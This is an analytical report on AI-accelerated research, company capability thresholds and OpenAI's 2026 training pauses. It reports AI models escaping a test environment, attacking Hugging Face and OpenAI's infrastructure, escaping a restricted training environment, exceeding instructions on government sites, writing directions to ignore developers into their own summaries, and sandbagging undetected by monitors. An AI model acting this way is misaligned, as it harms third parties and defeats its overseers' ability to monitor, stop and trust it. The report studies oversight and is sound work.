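METR calls this view substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. Hiring is one candidate. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

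For now, the speed-up comes mainly from people getting more done, so the 80% also doesn't mean that Claude does 80% of the research. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

### Why doubled progress takes more than doubled labour

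Staff reported four times the output, and METR found about twice the progress. A simple production formula shows how both could be true. Let P be the pace of progress, L the amount of research labour, human and AI together, and k a constant:

P = k × L^a

If compute is fixed, the exponent a is below 1, because more researchers have to share the same chips and some will test nearly identical ideas. If a is one half, the pace of progress varies with the square root of labour, so doubling the labour raises the pace by only about 41%, and it takes four times the labour to double the pace.

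Nobody has established the right exponent for Anthropic, so the table is only illustrative. It gives the increase in labour needed for three speed-ups.

| Exponent a | Labour for 1.4 times the pace | Labour for 1.9 times the pace | Labour for twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 4 times |
| 0.33 | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 8 times |

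With an exponent of one half, the fourfold output that staff reported gives exactly the doubled pace that METR estimated, but the match means little. METR argues in a note that eight times as much code plausibly means researchers are somewhat more than twice as productive, and doubled labour would give only 1.4 times the original pace. The formula also leaves out growth in compute. If P varies with the square root of the product of labour and compute, doubling both also doubles the pace.

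The formula explains why an agent usually affects a company less than it affects a researcher's day, and why a company with plenty of agents will want more chips.

### What Anthropic could hide and what METR could disclose

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

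Anthropic used its right to redact and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says so at the top of the assessment and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Readers therefore see the conclusion and the weaker part of the case for it, and know only that a stronger part exists. They can examine the estimate of 1.9, as dprkay did, but have little evidence for checking the 80%. METR also saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. This claim matters more for the future than the doubling does, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The assessment also identifies one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration only as a "redacted non-AI factor", which is the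 detail that readers who doubt AI is responsible would most like to know.

The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because an account of what made Anthropic's training faster would be useful to every rival, and publishing it could speed up the race that Amodei had asked the industry to slow. But the right to redact would also let a company remove evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public has no way to tell which kind of information was removed.

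METR could at least contradict Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

Critics disagree about whether this was a good bargain. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and wants the US Congress to obtain the full version. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold the most compelling evidence, and points out that OpenAI publishes more. A regulator with the full text could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

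The arrangement also depended on Anthropic inviting METR, and an evaluator that relies on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it takes no fee. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make it harder for the company to favour the most agreeable one. These evaluators would still have no power to stop the research. METR could see much of what was happening at Anthropic and estimate roughly how fast research was going, but the decision to slow down remained with the company's managers.

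### Narayanan's objection to a chain of inferences

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to Anthropic's September chart before METR published its assessment. He welcomed the chart but objected to the conclusions people drew from it. In his view, AI taking over more tasks does not mean that a whole process is automated, automating a process does not mean that progress is faster, faster progress does not mean that AI is improving itself, and AI improving itself does not mean that an intelligence explosion is near.

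His main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code and ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way. If people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, AI can do it. People still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Even Level 5 on Anthropic's chart seems to him to mean full autonomy on single tasks, not a model that builds its successor.

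Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may have similar ideas. A laboratory may also pursue productivity instead of progress, because productivity is easy to see and progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

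METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much work went into them, and found that progress at Anthropic had become faster, at least on tasks with clear answers. That is evidence against Narayanan's prediction that more automation would make little difference to results. But code per engineer rose eightfold, while the pace of progress roughly doubled by METR's central estimate and only about tripled at the top of its range. So he was right that most of the increase in activity would not show up as progress. The paradox is harder to answer with benchmarks, because a company whose scores are rising has good reason to keep doing what raises them.

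Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is a good thing. He argues that people don't need to be involved in every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can oversee it. He thinks closed loops with no people in them are a better target for regulation than compute. But companies have a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change.

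### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In September, Naam (2026) accepted in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI was helping to improve AI, but estimated that the effect would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and that new ideas get harder to find.

In a simplified model, each unit of progress people make improves AI enough to add another f units, which in turn add f², and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − f) if f is below 1, and grows without limit if f is 1 or more. If this feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for unlimited growth, f is 0.1 to 0.2, so AI raises the total by only 11% to 25%.

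METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times what it was, f is about 0.41, and the loop would have to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. At 1.3 times, f is about 0.23, and the loop would have to be more than four times stronger. This calculation is simpler than Naam's own model and assumes that f stays constant, but f might rise as models improve or fall as easy ideas run out. METR's finding undermines Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, which was one step of his case, but it doesn't show that progress has begun to run away. Naam had said that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

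His November essay instead compares benchmarks with real work. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. For real work, Naam derives horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's. The benchmark estimate is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

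An 80% bar is strict. The horizons would be longer at the 50% bar that METR also uses, so OpenAI's agents can finish some tasks longer than 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that an agent can fail at real work because the task was impossible. Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, but outsiders can't check this until it publishes comparable data.

A short horizon means that an agent can't work alone for long, while METR's doubling measures how fast a company with both agents and people improves its models, so both can be accurate. An agent that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a week. Naam's data are good evidence that full automation of research is further away than the benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence about how fast research progresses while people remain involved.

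### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR shares some of these doubts about benchmarks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

One difficulty is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. METR had found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR has since added much longer tasks, but someone has to estimate how long each would take a person, and timing people on a month's work is slow and expensive. Even with long tasks, the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes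 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Comparing people with and without AI has also become difficult. In METR's first such experiment, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When METR tried again with newer tools, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once, and much of the work at AI companies is now done this way.

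Judgement is the hardest thing to test, because no program can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included some tasks of this kind. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR still has to rely on people to design the tests for Anthropic's next model, even though Anthropic can use Claude to build that model faster.

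## Company thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies use tests like METR's to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs those safeguards. All three policies include thresholds for AI research.

A threshold lets a company make a difficult decision early. While a danger is still hypothetical, the company writes down which model capabilities would make its current safeguards inadequate. It then tests its new models, and if one reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards or halt. Without a threshold, managers would be deciding what counts as dangerous when they had the most to lose by stopping.

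In biology, testers can ask a model for the help an attacker would need and see what it provides. Automated research is harder to test for because most of the definitions concern the pace of a whole company's research, while a test measures only how a model does on a set of tasks.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which means it either is a superhuman research-scientist agent or can produce a new generation of model, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustain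 that pace for several months.

OpenAI requires security controls for a High model, such as strict limits on who can access the model's weights. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for that level. OpenAI treats High as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments needed for Critical.

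OpenAI's framework lists few safeguards for models rated High in self-improvement. Models rated High in cybersecurity need safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses them internally on a large scale, but the self-improvement list has no such requirement. Elsewhere in the framework, however, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High.

OpenAI describes the speed test for Critical as a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, three months is long enough for about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, so by the time the company confirmed the speed-up, its research agents could be three generations newer than the ones that began it. The superhuman agent is the leading indicator, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally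 flawed* asks how superhuman performance at the Critical level would differ from that.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, receives test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can decide without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

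These rules are looser than the ones OpenAI began with. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version removed the medium level and lets OpenAI release a High model once its leaders accept that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

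### From a debugging test to a High rating

OpenAI's definition of High concerns a model's effect on the company's researchers, but its tests are narrower. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes five of them. In one, the model had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. This was below the "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may be High.

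With only 41 bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a model near the cutoff could land on either side by chance. Another test asked Astra to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI cautions that success on this test doesn't show that a model can design and run frontier training. OpenAI had also dropped two older tests, one because models were close to the maximum score and one because some of its problems turned out to be impossible.

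Three days after publishing the card, OpenAI announced its automated research intern and published its figures on agent use. The announcement doesn't contradict the card, since an intern is not a mid-career engineer. But the usage figures are more direct evidence of whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of High than a debugging score is.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by November 17, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra a new rating of High and rated its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. The new rating probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI already considered both models Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that calls for stricter safeguards. It is harder to tell how far Astra is from the Critical level for self-improvement, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for that level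 in biology and cybersecurity, but its only such section under self-improvement is for High.

All such tests depend on the model trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging, the model could do so without the company's monitors catching it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be, although the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. In its framework, OpenAI proposes to deal with sandbagging by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or by assuming a cautiously high score.

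### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 threshold, which a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective training compute". This measure combines the amount of compute with improvements in how well developers use it. The acceleration had to fit two years of growth, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about a thousandfold increase in one year.

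In March 2025, Anthropic made these into two separate thresholds, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). If a model crossed the lower threshold, for entry-level work, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. But it admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this, and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which was a sensible response to the doubt because the reports did not depend on deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

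Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3, which introduced regular Risk Reports estimating the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. The new version described the research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

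If the threshold had referred to productivity, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have put the company far beyond it. Anthropic says the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, and the 2024 wording supports this because it was also about overall progress. Even so, the company decided a question that its own compliance depended on.

The April update also made clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it to. Under version 2, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. These powers don't let the trustees stop a project.

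### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two research thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the rate as an example, but the September version has no number. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

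The cost condition could delay the warning. A model that replaced a team at five times the team's cost wouldn't meet the definition, but a company in a hurry might pay that much.

Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds. In September 2025, it made the useful decision to extend this rule to large-scale internal use for the advanced research levels. Internal governance councils review the plans. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the framework's critical levels, but that judgement is a year old and concerns an older model.

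| Threshold | What it measures | What the company does about it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Applies security controls | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or generations of models arriving five times as fast as in 2024 | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same, and the board can reverse the decision |
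| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall capabilities | Assesses the risk in regular Risk Reports | Management, though trustees can request an outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | Substantially faster AI progress, or the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Strengthens security and reviews a safety case, including for large-scale internal use | Internal governance councils |

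A model could cross one company's threshold while staying below another's. For example, a 2.5-times speed-up caused entirely by AI would put a model over Anthropic's threshold but at only half the pace of OpenAI's Critical level.

### Had Anthropic's models crossed the line?

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. The report covers "Model 2", an unreleased system that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research low and said its models had not crossed its early warning threshold. In its November review of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July.

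Anthropic's main argument was about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's own figures give this some support, implying that even in October AI alone had raised the pace to only about 1.7 times what it had been.

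A cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models were scoring close to the maximum. Saturated tests can't show that a model is still below a threshold, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the February report, had already concluded, even after METR had seen some of the non-public evidence, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

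METR's central estimate for the whole speed-up is 1.9, but its confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, leaves room for AI alone to have doubled the pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone has doubled the pace once the total speed-up reaches 2.25, since 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. That total is well inside the interval. These figures describe October, and the pace in July was probably somewhat lower, but it is still fair to call a doubling from AI alone "plausible".

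The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024, whereas METR's baseline began in March 2024, about when progress on Epoch AI's public index became some 90% faster. If the pace before then was close to the 2018–2024 average, Anthropic was improving its models about 3.6 times as fast as that average by October 2026 (1.9 × 1.9). Much of the 2024 acceleration probably didn't come from AI doing research. In its April clarification, Anthropic referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which suggests that only the acceleration caused by AI should count. Nobody can measure that directly, because it would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

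Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold made little difference in the short term, because Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low and Anthropic would have had to publish another Risk Report either way. To argue that its models are safe, the company can point to their limits as long as they can't do much research alone. Once they may have crossed the threshold, it has to show that its monitoring and the models' alignment would hold even if they could do that research. OpenAI acknowledged a similar shift in 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

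METR's position is stronger for a threshold meant as an early warning. If Anthropic is too early in declaring that the threshold has been crossed, it does some safety work sooner than necessary, but if it is too late, it has been relying on limits that its models no longer have.

### Companies that judge their own models

METR could disagree only because Anthropic let it see evidence and publish a different conclusion. Otherwise, the company writes the definition, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

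These thresholds can fail even if companies don't cheat. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic reasonably argued that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. Such omissions make a model look less capable, and a company that wants to release the model has little incentive to look for them.

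Outside testing is rarest for automated research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks and for sandbagging, but not for self-improvement. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra likewise describes outside cybersecurity tests but only OpenAI's own work on self-improvement. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that OpenAI say in advance which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level.

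Outsiders can struggle to apply a company's definition even after a public incident. In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI needed to explain much better how its threshold worked. Self-improvement will be even harder to judge from outside, because there may be no victim to report it.

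One argument for letting companies write the definitions is that they see new abilities first, and a regulator that had fixed the tests in 2023 would probably have chosen ones that are useless by now. Companies also sometimes disclose more than they have to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

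The company could keep revising its definitions while an outside body with access to the internal evidence decided whether a given model met them. METR came close to this role at Anthropic, but its opinion was not binding and came in November, about models that Anthropic had been using by July.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Independent judgement can also weaken inside a company. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and adds that the company described the change as streamlining before going public.

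OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on August 18. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web conceded it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

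The two accounts largely agree on the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists may well do better work close to the researchers who know their field.

In its framework, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A research agent with strong hacking skills could therefore be more dangerous than either its cybersecurity or self-improvement rating suggests. Below the chief executive, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are now responsible for considering the two risks together.

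## OpenAI's 2026 training pause and its safety cases

OpenAI paused part of its training of unreleased models in July 2026, restricted work on a single model in August, and paused training again in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models accessed a limited amount of private data. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses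 six new safety incidents* that OpenAI considers this the most severe incident of its kind so far.

The agents did respect one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) uses the incident as an example of how values taught in one setting can fail to carry over to another. Research agents are especially exposed to this problem because research keeps putting them in situations their training did not cover.

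Many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many incidents like this one. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's controls had been insufficient, but also that its models had improved faster than it expected. If weak security were the only cause, OpenAI could fix it and continue, but if the models' behaviour also contributed, the company needs new evidence about every more capable model it trains.

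### What OpenAI stopped

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while other research continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

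The August restrictions concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the attack. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. From that day, staff could run Astra only in higher-security research environments, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move there on August 18. OpenAI published the model's system card on September 3, less than four weeks after the restrictions began. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

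OpenAI restricted Astra because of its Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models, whereas it paused training in July after an accident. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it described the pause as a commitment it had carried out after the incident. The September description fits the dates better, since the company stopped training more than two weeks before it announced its concerns about Astra.

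### Who could stop the training, and who knew

OpenAI uses "we" throughout its accounts of the pause and doesn't name anyone who gave the order. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, and the board could have reversed it.

By mid-August, OpenAI had also given its safety, security and research teams a part in stopping individual runs. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, these teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because nobody has to prove that a run is dangerous before stopping it, but it applies only to problems that the monitoring system detects.

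No outside body appears to have taken part in the July decision. US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August 10, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

The public learned about the attack in July and about the Astra restrictions on the day they began. But OpenAI did not describe the two-week pause until August 18, when it also briefed reporters, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. By then the two weeks were over, so outsiders had no chance to check whether training had stopped or to argue for a longer pause. The compute figures became public on September 6.

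On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a procedure for reporting future ones. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family had written directions to ignore developers' messages into the summaries it kept of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as observed in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest one.

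Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and anyone who disagrees with a decision to keep an incident private can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. The deadlines are therefore firmest for the least important incidents, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably take longer to publish.

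### Where the compute went

In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, and this rise offset about 85% of the fall. From these percentages one can work out how much of the total Astra had been using. Let A be the Astra-class allocation before the restrictions and B the allocation to all other models:

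0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A, so Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, which the table sets at 100.

| | Before the restrictions | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

OpenAI cut its Astra work by more than half, but its total compute fell by only about 2%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the compute "moved rather than stopped".

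The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Astra's allocation had already dropped after the July shutdown, and most of the Astra experiments between then and August 6, measured by GPU use, were meant to test safety and security improvements. The 59.2% is therefore a poor measure of how much ordinary Astra training the restrictions displaced. GPU use also doesn't measure progress. Researchers had chosen to use those GPUs for Astra, so whatever they did instead was presumably less valuable to them.

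The same arithmetic applies to any restriction on one model. If the model uses a share s of the compute, the restriction cuts its use by a fraction c, and other work takes up a fraction r of what becomes free, then

Fall in total compute = s × c × (1 − r)

Even a complete ban on Astra would have reduced the total by only about 4%, if other work had still taken up 85% of the freed compute. A restriction would have more effect if the restricted model dominated the company's training. If Astra had been using 80% of the compute, other models would have had to triple their use to take up the same share of the compute freed by an equal percentage cut, and few research teams could find good uses for that many chips in a week.

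Restricting one model can keep it from doing harm, which was OpenAI's main purpose in August, but it does little to slow a company down. Researchers can use the freed compute to train another model of similar ability, or to develop methods to apply to the restricted model later. The July shutdown had a greater effect because it closed a service that many training runs relied on, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply.

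A rule that covers every model above a certain level of ability also leaves fewer loopholes. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models) it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore do only about 83% as much of the monitored work (1 ÷ 1.2). This slows that work more than the Astra restrictions slowed the total.

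OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute after a restriction. A company could, for example, reserve that compute for alignment research. Compute at rival companies is a separate problem. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### The second pause

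OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) instead links the pause to an incident on September 20, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it failed. TechSpot's explanation is probably better because it relies on OpenAI's own incident report, although both events may have influenced the decision.

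An order to stop is useless if the mechanism for carrying it out fails. On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads".

The public heard about the second pause within a day. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to need to pause again. Resuming therefore depended on the company's own confidence, and OpenAI had given outsiders no standard for judging whether that confidence was justified. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, discusses the return to frontier training.

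### What a safety case for training must contain

On September 28, three days after the second pause began, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether training may go ahead. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

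According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For a training run, the claim might be that the model will not cause serious damage before staff can stop it. The evidence might be a thousand tests in which the model behaved well. In the argument, the developer has to explain why those tests would have revealed a dangerous model, because the results prove very little without that explanation.

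Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in the 1960s. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers in several industries now use them throughout a system's life, from development to decommissioning. Early proposals for frontier AI were narrower. The definitions quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concern whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI was right to apply safety cases to training as well, since its models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

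The document must cover alignment training, technical containment and monitoring, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For alignment, staff have to find and fix training tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents did, so that investigators can trace the origins of a problem.

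Another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately, and presents the results in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. This may be the most useful part of the procedure, because it makes finding faults somebody's job. It will work only if the company gives that person enough time and doesn't punish them for delaying an important run.

Next, the safety case goes to three senior leaders: the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, it would get past all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Under a majority vote, it would get through half the time. But the reviewers are not independent, since they work for the same company and read the same document. If they all tend to miss the same flaws, three vetoes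 protect little better than one. The vetoes would also be weaker if the chief executive could overrule them.

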